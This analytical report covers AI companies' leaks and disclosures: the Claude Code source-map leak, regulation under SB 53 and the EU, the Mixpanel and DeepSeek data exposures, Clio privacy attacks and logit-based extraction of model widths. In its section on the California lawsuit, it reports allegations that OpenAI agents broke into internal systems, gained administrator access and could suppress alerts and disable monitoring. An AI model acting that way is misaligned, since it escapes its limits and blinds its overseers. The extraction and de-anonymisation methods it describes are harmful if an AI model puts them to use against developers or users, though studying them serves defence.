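Anthropic closed off the files on 26 March, after Fortune told the company about them. It blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said that the drafts did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. It also confirmed that it was testing a new model with some customers and called it a "step change" in ability. Denying the model's existence would have achieved little once a reporter had the draft announcement. But competitors could learn from the confirmation that the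 draft described a working model, not just a plan.

### Half a million lines of code

Claude Code is a program that lets Anthropic's models write and run software on a user's computer. Anthropic distributes it through npm, a public library of JavaScript software. Before a release, a tool compresses the program into a form that computers can run but people find hard to read. Programmers keep a separate file, called a source map, that links the compressed version to the original so they can trace faults. Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with its 59.8-megabyte source map included.

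Trend Micro, a security company, found that the map contained the original code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the map pointed to an archive of the code on Anthropic's cloud storage. Both accounts may be right. If outsiders could download the archive without a password, Anthropic made a second mistake by leaving it unlocked, since the address of a locked archive would have been useless to them.

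The leak exposed about 512,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files. This code was the "harness", the software around a model that gives it instructions for using other programs and limits what it may do. The leak did not include model weights, and Anthropic said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, notes that some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness, so competitors could study it to improve their own products.

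Axios reported that the files also revealed unreleased features and internal data on how Anthropic's models perform. According to a press report quoted on Slashdot, programmers found a function that reviews past tasks and consolidates the model's memories, and an instruction that appeared to tell Claude Code in some cases not to reveal that it is an AI when it publishes code. Roy Paz of the security firm LayerX found further evidence of a model called Capybara, a name that had appeared in the draft about Mythos.

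Paz thought the greater danger was that details of Anthropic's internal processes and programming interfaces might help skilled attackers get around its safeguards. That is plausible, but nobody has publicly traced an attack to those details.

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error". Paz suspected that someone had bypassed the normal safeguards, but Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had. If so, the safeguards were too weak to catch the file. According to the news aggregator Particle News, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed a missed manual step. Anthropic had already exposed the code of an early version in February 2025, so it knew that this could happen.

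### How long three hours lasted

The exposure seems to have lasted longer than the roughly three hours that Miller (2026) reported in *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*. The npm records quoted by hari7261 (2026), in *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026*, show that Anthropic published the version at 22:36 UTC on 30 March. VentureBeat (2026) reported that Chaofan Shou, an intern at the startup Solayer Labs, announced his discovery on X at 4:23 a.m. Eastern time (08:23 UTC) the next day, nearly ten hours after publication. Miller's figure may cover only the time from Shou's post to the file's removal, but anyone who noticed the file earlier could have copied it without telling anyone.

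Shou's post included a download link, and within hours copies had spread across GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users had made more than 40,000 copies by the time Anthropic removed the package, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Anthropic sent GitHub copyright notices, and GitHub initially reported acting against a network of 8,100 repositories. Anthropic then narrowed its request to one repository and 96 copies, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. These counts are hard to compare because a network on GitHub can include repositories that contain none of the leaked files.

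A competitor needs only one copy, and 400 would have remained even if Anthropic had removed 99 per cent of 40,000. A notice to GitHub also can't remove copies on private computers. One programmer used AI tools to rewrite Claude Code's functions in other programming languages, hoping to keep the information available without risking a takedown. Copyright protects code as written, and perhaps close translations of it, but not the underlying ideas.

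Trade-secret law offers some help, because knowingly using a secret acquired by accident or mistake can count as misappropriation under the U.S. Code. But Anthropic would have to show that the information was still secret after thousands of programmers had read it. Removing the file quickly was still worthwhile, because it kept the code from some casual readers and gave Anthropic evidence that it had tried to protect what remained secret.

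### What a release check can catch

A release check inspects the finished package, because a packaging mistake may not show up in the code that engineers reviewed. The safest version uses a list of the files customers need, and the publishing program stops if the package contains any others. A list of forbidden files is less safe because it misses any confidential file that nobody thought to add.

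A second check could stop any release much larger than the last one. In Anthropic's case, the source map alone might have triggered it. The company could also publish each version to an internal copy of npm first and have a colleague or a program try to recover the original code.

These checks need to run automatically, because a person who has to approve a list of files every day will soon stop reading it closely. Releases can be that frequent: npm records show new versions of Claude Code on 30 March, 31 March and 1 April. An automatic check still causes delays, for example when an engineer forgets to list a legitimate new file, but the engineer finds out immediately and can correct the list within minutes.

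The equivalent for a website is to make every new file private until someone publishes it. People will still forget to change the setting, but then a picture will be missing from an article and readers will complain. Under Anthropic's old default, forgetting caused no visible problem. A developer could also run a program that tries to fetch every draft without logging in and raises an alarm if it succeeds. Outsiders can run similar searches, and Nolan notes that AI coding tools have made it easier to find exposed files and spot patterns in their names.

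On 22 April, OpenAI made a mistake that checking files wouldn't have prevented. Some users of its coding tool Codex saw GPT-5.5 and several other unreleased models in a menu, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology site that relied on users' posts and screenshots. The menu also listed oai-2.1, Arcanine and several versions of glacier-alpha. Some users managed to send prompts before OpenAI removed the entries. One claimed that GPT-5.5 took three minutes to fix a problem that had held him up for four hours.

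Hiding the names would have fixed only one of two faults, because OpenAI's servers also answered people who had no permission to use the models. Testing with an ordinary customer account before each change to the menu could have revealed both. The leak probably did little damage to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched the next day. The other names may have been more useful to competitors, as hints of unannounced work. Some users suspected a deliberate tease, but nobody has produced evidence for this.

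### What developers choose to report

Developers usually say much more in a system card about how they tested a model than about how they built it. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, architecture, training data or the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. Most readers don't need those details to judge a test of whether a model helps people make weapons.

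Omissions are harder to notice than redactions. A black bar or a note in brackets shows readers that something is missing, and they can ask why. If a developer runs 30 tests and describes 25, readers may never learn about the other five, so a system card with no visible redactions can conceal more than a heavily redacted one.

Anthropic's risk reports assess how dangerous its models are, including the risks from models that automate AI research. The assessment depends on facts that Anthropic would rather keep private, such as how much its own engineers rely on the models, so it publishes one version and has shown a private one to METR.

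The public can't read the private version, but METR published its disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold. In its separate October assessment, METR could also tell readers that redactions had removed important evidence.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires some of this reporting. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

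A developer may redact these documents only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. But no official approves the redactions in advance, and the developer doesn't have to send the state a complete copy, so the five-year rule helps mainly if an investigator later has reason to demand the unredacted information.

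Developers don't have to publish a report on a model until outsiders can use it, so they could run a more capable model internally for months without telling the public anything about it. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't obtain these summaries through a public-records request.

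Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their riskiest models by the time they release the model. They may redact the report only if national security law requires them to, and the public gets at most a summary.

| Disclosure | What it contains | Who can read it | What the developer can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework and model reports | Safety procedures, summaries of risk assessments, use of outside evaluators | Everyone | Trade secrets and security details, with an explanation |
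| SB 53 summaries on internal use | Assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company | The Office of Emergency Services | Detail beyond a summary |
| EU model report | A model's risks, tests and safeguards | The AI Office | Only what national security law protects |
| US share offering | Finances, plans and main risks | Everyone, after public filing | Certain confidential terms that wouldn't matter to investors |
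| Lawsuit | Allegations and evidence | The parties, and usually the public | Material a judge agrees to protect |

Developers that sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was preparing to do, also have to disclose information to investors. A company can submit a draft of its US prospectus confidentially to the SEC, but must publish it at least 15 days before presenting the offering to investors. The prospectus must describe the main threats to the business, which for an AI developer may include lawsuits, dependence on a few chip suppliers and failures of its models. The company can redact some contract terms, but investors may sue if it hides something that matters to them.

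SEC rules adopted in 2023 also require a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response. The Claude Code leak shows how much judgment it takes to decide what is material. VentureBeat called it "a strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property", but Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at $19 billion a year, and the company might have argued that the leak wouldn't affect an investor's decision.

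### From a regulator's file to a court

Reports that a developer gives an authority in confidence can still become public if the authority sues. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleged that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that OpenAI itself had given the attorney general's office. The figure is not a count of confirmed attacks on other organisations, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

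The complaint also alleges that some agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. An outsider learns from this that the company's internal barriers failed, but not which barrier or how. A complaint can usually omit those details because the state only has to set out its case at this stage.

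More may come out as a lawsuit proceeds, because each side can demand documents from the other. A judge can forbid the lawyers to share confidential ones, but if a party relies on such a document at trial, the public can normally see it. California judges may seal a record only if an overriding interest outweighs the public's right to read it, and they must seal no more than necessary. They would probably seal source code but not an embarrassing message from an executive. The Economic Security Project, which campaigns against OpenAI's restructuring, has already used text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives that came out in Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

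California also used OpenAI's voluntary disclosures against it. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta cited the company's October report that agents working inside it could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research paper that found more capable models are harder to supervise. The complaint may lead company lawyers to advise publishing less.

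Withholding information is also a legal risk. California Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of making deceptive promises about safety, and his office said the full extent of the problem was unknown because OpenAI hadn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had published technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with the state. A court might treat a company more leniently for promptly reporting its own failures, but OpenAI couldn't count on that when it decided what to publish.

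Like California, Alabama has asked OpenAI for information. It issued a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and it too may later use OpenAI's answers in court.

### Three clues to a launch

Lawyers may approve a filing, recruiters write a job advertisement and engineers edit a menu without anyone reviewing the three together. Details that are harmless separately can reveal sensitive information when combined, which security specialists call the mosaic effect.

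Suppose a developer called Larch plans to launch a model for hospitals in June. It advertises for a manager to sell to hospitals "ahead of a summer launch". On 12 May, the name "larch-health" appears in a product menu for ten minutes. A few days later, Larch files a prospectus that mentions marketing costs for a new healthcare product in the quarter ending 30 June.

The advertisement shows who the customers are, the menu suggests that the model already works, and the filing gives a deadline. From these, a competitor can conclude that Larch will probably launch a medical model by 30 June. If Larch always launches on Thursdays, there are only seven possible launch dates between the menu error and the end of the quarter. That may give the competitor enough time to offer hospitals a discount on a two-year contract before Larch's salespeople arrive.

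The competitor can also estimate how confident to be. From Larch's history, it starts with a 10 per cent chance of such a launch in the period, or odds of 1 to 9. It judges that Larch would be three times as likely to place the advertisement if a launch were coming as if it weren't, six times as likely to have the name in its menu, and four times as likely to report the marketing costs. If the clues are independent, the competitor can multiply the odds by each number:

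(1 ÷ 9) × 3 × 6 × 4 = 8, or odds of 8 to 1.

| What the competitor has seen | Chance of a launch by 30 June |
|---|---|
| None of the clues | 10% |
| The job advertisement | 25% |
| The menu entry | 40% |
| The filing | 31% |
| All three | 89% |

Together the clues make the launch nearly certain, though no single clue makes it more likely than not. Larch's staff might truthfully say that each had revealed almost nothing.

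The competitor could be overconfident, because the advertisement and the filing may both come from the same business plan. If the filing adds no new information, the chance falls to 67 per cent. The forecast could also be wrong because plans change. ITPro reported that OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model because of safety worries, so even a correct guess about its original plans would have produced a wrong forecast.

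People pieced together real clues in much the same way before GPT-5.5 launched. Excélsior's *OpenAI revela GPT-5.5 tras errores, pistas en X y un frenesí* describes signs on 19 April that OpenAI was testing an unannounced model at scale, and the menu entry three days later. OpenAI then posted the characters "NS41" on X, evidently as a deliberate hint. They decode to "5.5" in Base64, a common way of writing computer data as text. By 23 April, the day of the launch, traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a release at 86 per cent.

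Larch could have one person keep a list of what is already public and check each new document against it. The recruiter could then advertise for someone to sell "to large organisations", though fewer people with hospital experience might apply. The filing would be harder to change, since Larch can't leave out information investors need just because a competitor could combine it with other public details. Larch therefore has to be more careful with the advertisement and the menu.

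### Evidence that readers can't see

The mosaic effect can give a developer good reason to redact a detail that looks harmless. It also makes redactions harder to challenge. Almost any fact could reveal something confidential when combined with others, and an outsider who doesn't know those other facts can't tell whether the developer is being careful or hiding a failure.

Suppose Larch reports that its safety monitor caught 96 of 100 planted attacks, but removes the descriptions of the attacks. The redaction is reasonable, because publishing the four that succeeded would teach people how to beat the monitor. But readers then can't tell how difficult the attacks were, or whether Larch had used the same ones to build the monitor. If it had, the result would be little evidence of how well the monitor handles new attacks.

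Larch could keep the attacks secret and still say who designed them, whether the monitor's builders had seen them, and how much time the attackers had. A skilled reader could then judge the test fairly well. An outside reviewer could read the full descriptions and report whether the four misses had anything worrying in common. If Larch can't share even this much, it should make a weaker claim, for example that the monitor caught most of the attacks in an internal test that nobody outside the company has checked.

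A developer could also make it easier to detect later changes to the hidden evidence by publishing a cryptographic hash of the full report alongside the redacted version. The hash is a short code computed from the whole file. In practice, it wouldn't reveal the contents of a long report, but changing even one word would produce a different code. A court or regulator that obtained the full report years later could use the hash to confirm that it was the original, though not that it was accurate. Together with SB 53's five-year rule, this would keep a developer from changing its evidence undetected after something had gone wrong.

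## Customer and usage records exposed at Mixpanel and DeepSeek

AI services also record every login, prompt and error as telemetry, or usage data, which nobody drafts or reviews. Much of this data describes customers, and copies often end up in several databases and with several suppliers. In January 2025, a security company found chat logs from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in a database that anyone on the internet could open. That November, hackers took details of OpenAI's customers from Mixpanel, one of OpenAI's suppliers.

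### Four kinds of record

A service can't send a correct bill without counting a customer's requests, and engineers can't easily fix a fault without knowing when it happened and on which device. Different purposes call for different records:

| Kind of record | Typical contents | Why the service collects it | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account data | Name, email address, employer, payment details | To bill and contact customers | Who the customers are |
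| Device data | Browser, operating system, approximate location | To fix faults and notice suspicious logins | Where a customer is, and which account might be hers |
| Event logs | Time of each request, model used, length, errors | To charge for use, find faults, detect abuse and decide what to build | How much a customer uses the service, and when |
| Conversation text | Prompts, uploaded files, answers | To show users their history, investigate misuse and sometimes train models | Anything the customer wrote |

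Account data, device data and event logs, often called metadata, can expose a customer's plans even without the text of any conversation. If 40 chemists at one drug company open accounts on the same day, a competitor who saw these records could guess that the company has started a new project. The records are also sensitive for the AI developer, because a rival with a list of the developer's largest customers would know whom to offer a discount.

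Routine operations create copies of customer and usage records. A script on a web page sends click data to an analytics company, a server logs each request, an engineer copies a week of logs to a test system, and data contractors may receive conversations to grade. If the developer deletes a record from its main database, the other copies remain.

### Names and browsers at Mixpanel

Mixpanel's software shows companies how people use their websites and apps. OpenAI used it on the website where developers manage their access to its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025). Mixpanel detected a smishing attack on 8 November 2025, according to its *Our response to a recent security incident*. Smishing means sending text messages that trick people into giving away passwords or other access.

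OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives a slightly different date, saying that Mixpanel learned on 9 November that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but didn't share the dataset until 25 November, 16 days later. The delay shows that a customer may have to wait for its supplier before it can find out what attackers took. OpenAI announced the breach on 26 November, and Mixpanel did so the next day, as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* reported.

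The dataset may have included users' names, email addresses, approximate locations (city, state and country), operating systems, browsers, the websites that referred them, and their account or organisation IDs. OpenAI said the dataset did not include chats, requests to its models, usage data, passwords, payment details, government IDs or API keys (the secret codes programs use to identify themselves to the service).

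Even so, an attacker could use these details to impersonate OpenAI convincingly, for example in an email that greets a developer by name, quotes her organisation's ID and warns that her account is about to close. OpenAI warned users about this and told them that it never asks for passwords or keys by email, text or chat.

OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its suppliers and said it would set stricter requirements for them. On 19 December it corrected its announcement, which had mentioned only API users, to say that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users who had sent a request to the help centre or logged in to the developer website. OpenAI said it had notified these users at the same time as the other affected users.

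OpenAI could have reduced the damage by sending Mixpanel less data. An analyst studying how people move through a website needs to know which clicks came from the same person, but a random number assigned to each user works as well as a name for this.

### Plain-text chats at DeepSeek

Wiz, a cloud-security company, examined DeepSeek's public systems soon after one of its models made DeepSeek famous. Wiz found about 30 DeepSeek web addresses, most of them for ordinary things such as the chatbot and its documentation. Within minutes, it found that two of them led to a database that anyone could query from a web browser without a password.

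One table held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January 2025. They contained users' chats and API keys in plain text, along with details of DeepSeek's internal services and how it organised its files. Wiz could have controlled the whole database. It warned that, depending on DeepSeek's settings, an intruder might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server. Wiz didn't test this for ethical reasons.

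According to Fortune (2025), DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it, and Wiz published its findings on 29 January. It is unclear whether anyone else had already copied the logs. If someone had, customers could replace any stolen keys but could not make their conversations private again. The number of people affected is also uncertain, because a single chat can produce many log entries.

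Conversation text often gets into logs by accident. An engineer looking for a fault may set the software to record each request in full and forget to turn this off. The log then contains everything the customer typed, and engineers who see logs as mere technical records may protect them less carefully than the chat database.

### Chats that pass through other companies

A customer who uses a model through a reseller also depends on the reseller's security. In August 2026, researchers at Cybernews found an open storage folder belonging to 302.ai, which lets customers use ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and other models through one account. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* counts 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs that recorded prompts, answers, times, costs and the model used. Some of the logs came from a sex-doll manufacturer's support chatbot,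 whose users may never have heard of 302.ai. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* reports that the folder stayed open for about a month after the discovery. Cybernews had no evidence that criminals had copied the files.

HD Moore, a researcher at the security company Dragos, tested these intermediaries with a canary trap. Between July and November 2026, he sent nearly two million requests to AI services as a customer, each with a different fake password, key or web address, so that any attempt to use one would show which request had leaked. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports signs of compromise at three or more companies that host models, and attempts to use some of the fake credentials within hours.

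Someone also opened some of the web addresses days after Moore sent them under a "zero retention" setting, which is supposed to stop a service from storing requests. Moore's test shows that a customer can't rely on the setting alone when several companies handle a request, though it doesn't show how common this is across the industry.

Developers also send some of this information to other companies themselves. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas et al., 2026) examined the websites of 42 AI chat services and found that 21 sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies and nine sent users' exact prompts. A title alone can embarrass someone, since chatbots often name a conversation after its subject, such as "Filing for bankruptcy". Many services also sent users' email addresses, so a tracking company could link a conversation to a particular person.

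*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examined nine leading AI services and found that several shared titles, prompts or screenshots with outside companies, often with an identifier that stayed the same over time. Some also let anyone with a conversation's web address open it, so a tracker that received the address could read the entire chat.

It is hard to say how much of this sharing counts as a leak. A developer that adds an advertising tracker has agreed to share some data, but the engineer who installed it may have expected that to include page visits and not the subjects of people's chats.

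### From 10,000 accounts to one

Removing names from a dataset protects people less than it seems to. Suppose an analytics supplier holds records on 10,000 accounts, with a random number in place of each name. It also records the user's city, browser and email domain (the part of the address after the @). One account in 200 is in Leeds, and one in ten uses Firefox. If browser choice has nothing to do with location, the average number of Firefox users in Leeds is

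10,000 × 1/200 × 1/10 = 5.

For example, an outsider might want to know what an engineer in Leeds is working on, and might have noticed in a video that she uses Firefox. If only one of the five accounts has her employer's email domain, it is probably hers. The outsider can then read the rest of that account's record, which might show that she has spent every evening for a month on the pages about medical uses.

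The outsider could still be wrong about her, because she may not use the service and the account may belong to a colleague with the same browser. The email domain would also help less if she had signed up through a free email provider, since thousands of other people would share that domain. But even an uncertain match is useful to a thief looking for people to deceive or a competitor looking for customers to approach.

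The supplier could make this much harder by keeping less precise records. If it stored only the country, and a quarter of the accounts were in Britain, 250 accounts would match the engineer's country and browser. Without the email domain, the outsider couldn't easily tell which of them was the engineer's.

### Keeping less, for less time

The surest way to keep a record from leaking is not to create it. Engineers can usually trace a fault from the time of a request, the part of the service that handled it and an error code. If the fault depends on the wording of the request, they could record the text for one hour or only for customers who have agreed. Some rare faults would then take longer to find.

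A service that has to recognise returning customers can replace each customer's email address with a code. It shouldn't calculate the code from the address alone, because a thief with a list of addresses could do the same calculation and look for matches. If the calculation also requires a secret key, stored elsewhere, the codes are of little use without it. But all the records with one code still belong to one person, so the thief may recognise her from the other details, as in Leeds. Changing the codes every month would limit how much history the thief could connect, but it would also stop analysts from seeing how many customers return after a year.

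Deleting records early limits how many a thief can take at once. If use is steady, a database that keeps logs for a year holds about 12 times as many records as one that keeps them for 30 days. The developer also has to delete any copies in backups and at suppliers, which is difficult if it hasn't kept a list of them.

Most staff need totals, so a developer can let them look up how many people used a feature but require a second person's approval to see names. The developer also has to withhold totals and averages for very small groups, because the average number of prompts per customer in a village with one customer is that customer's own number.

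A developer can also keep suppliers' scripts off the pages where people chat, pay or manage their keys. If it wants statistics about those pages, it can collect the data on its own server, remove the names and addresses, and send the supplier the rest. This takes more work than pasting in the supplier's script, and avoiding that work is much of the reason companies hire suppliers like Mixpanel.

### How Clio summarises conversations

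Developers have good reasons to study what people write to their models. They want to know what the product is used for, and researchers outside want to know how AI affects work and education. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns in conversations without staff reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Clio takes a random sample of conversations.
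2. A language model reads each one and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted help with. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
3. Software converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones together.
4. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A model reads some of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and short description, again without private details.
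6. Another check by a model removes any group whose description still contains something private.
7. A model arranges the groups under broader headings, and staff browse the result.

For example, a nurse in a small town might ask Claude to help her write a complaint about a surgeon, whom she names. The model's answer in the second step might be "the user wants help writing a workplace complaint". Clio would group this with hundreds of similar answers, and an analyst would see only the group's size and a name like "Draft workplace complaints". If only a few people had asked for such help, the analyst would not see the group at all.

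Anthropic tested this on 5,000 conversations. An automated checker scored the text at each stage from 1 (identifies a person or a very small group) to 5 (nothing identifying). About 10 per cent of the original conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with 1.5 per cent of the summaries. No final group description scored below 4. The checker was correct on 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples.

These are good results, but language models do both the summarising and the checking, so both may miss the same detail. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures at different stages could be related. They also say they couldn't easily give a mathematical guarantee of privacy for written descriptions, so they relied on tests instead.

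The protection makes the research less accurate. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The teams received only group descriptions and counts. Anthropic (2026) explains that a badly worded question can lead to misleading groups, and that these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results about Claude's users.

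Publishing this research also reveals commercial information. Tamkin and colleagues accepted that competitors could benefit from learning what people use Claude for, but published the most common uses because they thought the public should know. Anthropic withheld slightly more from the 2026 studies, altering or removing under 5 per cent of the groups, including descriptions of how people had got around its safeguards.

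### Attacks on the summaries

Before Anthropic published the outside teams' data, it gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify someone in it. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that they failed, but that they did link one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to require many more users in each group, which should make such links rarer but will also hide less common uses of Claude.

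Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had more success with a different approach in *CLIOPATRA*. They ran their own copy of Clio on a mix of invented medical conversations and real public ones, and planted conversations designed to make the system reveal a particular patient's illness. The automated privacy check missed serious leaks. Knowing only the patient's age, sex and one symptom, the researchers could recover the illness in up to 65 per cent of cases, and they were almost never wrong when they named one.

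When they reported the risk, Anthropic acknowledged it and described improvements it was considering. According to its appendix, such an attack would be extremely difficult in practice. An outsider wouldn't know which question or dates a study would cover, and planted conversations would still have to get into the random sample and past human reviewers.

Random sampling is probably the best of these defences. If a study used one conversation in 1,000, a particular patient's conversation would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included, whatever the attacker planted. An attacker who targeted a long list of people and needed only one of them to be included would have better odds, but would need to know something about each person and plant far more conversations.

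Annamalai and colleagues reply that people do send AI services huge numbers of automated messages, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know a study's design before it runs. Anthropic's appendix covers attackers who plant conversations and researchers who maliciously design a study, but not the two working together. Testing that combination would make the next audit more convincing, and Anthropic could reduce the risk now by withholding a study's dates from researchers until the sample is complete.

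### Deleting evidence of misuse

Clio protects privacy less when Anthropic uses it to look for misuse. For this use, Anthropic skips the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. They need to do this to identify which accounts to close.

In one case, Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they showed that someone was running a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic then removed. If Anthropic had deleted each conversation as soon as it ended, it could not have compared them.

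Longer investigations require older records. Suppose a bank tells a developer on 15 March that criminals used its model to write fraudulent emails on 20 January. If the developer deletes everything after 30 days, it can't find the account or check what else the criminals did. Keeping everything for five years would let it investigate almost any complaint, but a mistake like DeepSeek's could then expose five years of its customers' conversations.

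In 2025 Anthropic decided to keep chats for five years when users of its consumer plans let it train models on them, according to a summary by Plushcap (2025). One purpose was to improve the classifiers that detect harmful use. The change did not apply to business customers. Users who agree may not realise that a breach could then expose a much longer record of their chats.

A developer could keep different records for different lengths of time. It might delete conversation text after 30 days but keep event logs for a year, with names replaced by codes and the key held by the investigators. In the bank's case, the developer could still find accounts that had sent thousands of short requests on 20 January, though it couldn't read what they had asked.

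It might also keep conversations longer if a classifier flags them as suspicious. But Tamkin and colleagues found in 2024 that Anthropic's classifiers often flagged people who only wanted help with a CV, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information. Keeping every flagged conversation would therefore mean keeping some innocent people's addresses and job histories for years. Staff could delete the harmless conversations after a few weeks, but they would have to read the flagged ones to identify them.

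## What a running model's responses reveal about it and its users

A model's responses can reveal information its developer didn't intend to release, even if the developer deletes every stored conversation. The scores a model gives to possible next words can reveal part of its design, and an unusually fast reply can show that another customer recently sent the same text. Someone watching the encrypted messages between a user and a chatbot can sometimes guess the subject of the conversation. Unlike distillation, which copies what a model can do, these methods uncover how a company built its service or what people are asking it.

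### Counting a model's dimensions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before choosing each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and a token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so it computes about that many logits for each token it writes.

The model doesn't work out these scores independently. It first condenses everything it has read into a much shorter list of numbers, h. The length of this list, d, is the model's hidden width. The model then multiplies h by a fixed table of numbers, W, which has d columns and one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary:

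logits = W h.

Take a toy model with five tokens (V = 5) and a hidden width of two (d = 2). Its row in W for "perhaps" is (2, 1). If a prompt produces h = (3, 1), the score for "perhaps" is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. Three prompts might give these scores:

| Token | First prompt | Second prompt | Third prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| no | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| maybe | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| perhaps | 7 | 4 | 10 |
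| never | 2 | −1 | 5 |

The third column is twice the first minus the second. An outsider could discover this from the scores alone, without seeing W or h. The third prompt's scores for "yes" and "no" are enough to work out the multipliers, 2 and −1, which correctly predict the other three scores. Every further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns, because the model has only two numbers to vary. With a hidden width of three, the prediction would normally have failed.

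For a model of any width d, the lists of logits span at most d dimensions, however many someone collects, so d of the lists are enough to build all the others. An outsider can therefore find the width by collecting lists until new ones can be built from those already collected. Services usually return probabilities instead of logits, but the conversion loses only a constant added to every score, so the method still works.

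Rounding makes every list slightly different from a perfect mixture, so researchers measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction and look for the point where the variation suddenly drops almost to nothing. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this method on six open models and found the width to within one for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

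### A secret for $200

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues then tested five of its commercial models as they were on 1 January 2024. The service showed customers probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let them raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Using both features, the team could work out scores that OpenAI hadn't meant to show.

The researchers found widths of 1,024 for a model called ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for $1 or $2 each. Measuring two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right, but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

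Working independently, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used the same mathematics in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* to estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo had a width of about 4,096. The estimate cost under $1,000, and they published it. OpenAI could ask researchers it was working with to keep such figures secret, but it had no such influence over another team with an ordinary account.

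A competitor could use the width to guess a model's overall size. Two of the open models that Carlini and colleagues tested are also 4,096 wide, and each has about 7 billion weights. The guess would be rough, because the width doesn't show how many layers the model has.

For ada and babbage, Carlini and colleagues also recovered W itself, for $4 and $12, but only up to an unknown transformation. In the toy model, doubling every number in W and halving every number in h would leave the scores unchanged, so an outsider couldn't tell the two versions apart. They estimated that recovering W for GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $2,000 to $8,000, but didn't try it, to protect the model. W is a single layer, and they saw no obvious way to extend the method to the others. They also saw no immediate practical harm from knowing W. The result matters mainly because OpenAI had withheld these facts and an outsider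 could have obtained them cheaply.

### What it costs to hide the scores

OpenAI and Google both changed their services after Carlini and colleagues warned them, either blocking the method or making it more expensive. The 2024 prices are therefore out of date. The team considered several possible changes, most of which would take something away from honest customers:

| Change | What customers lose | What outsiders can still learn |
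|---|---|---|
| Stop customers adjusting scores | A way to steer or restrict the model's wording | Possibly some scores, through other settings such as the one that controls randomness |
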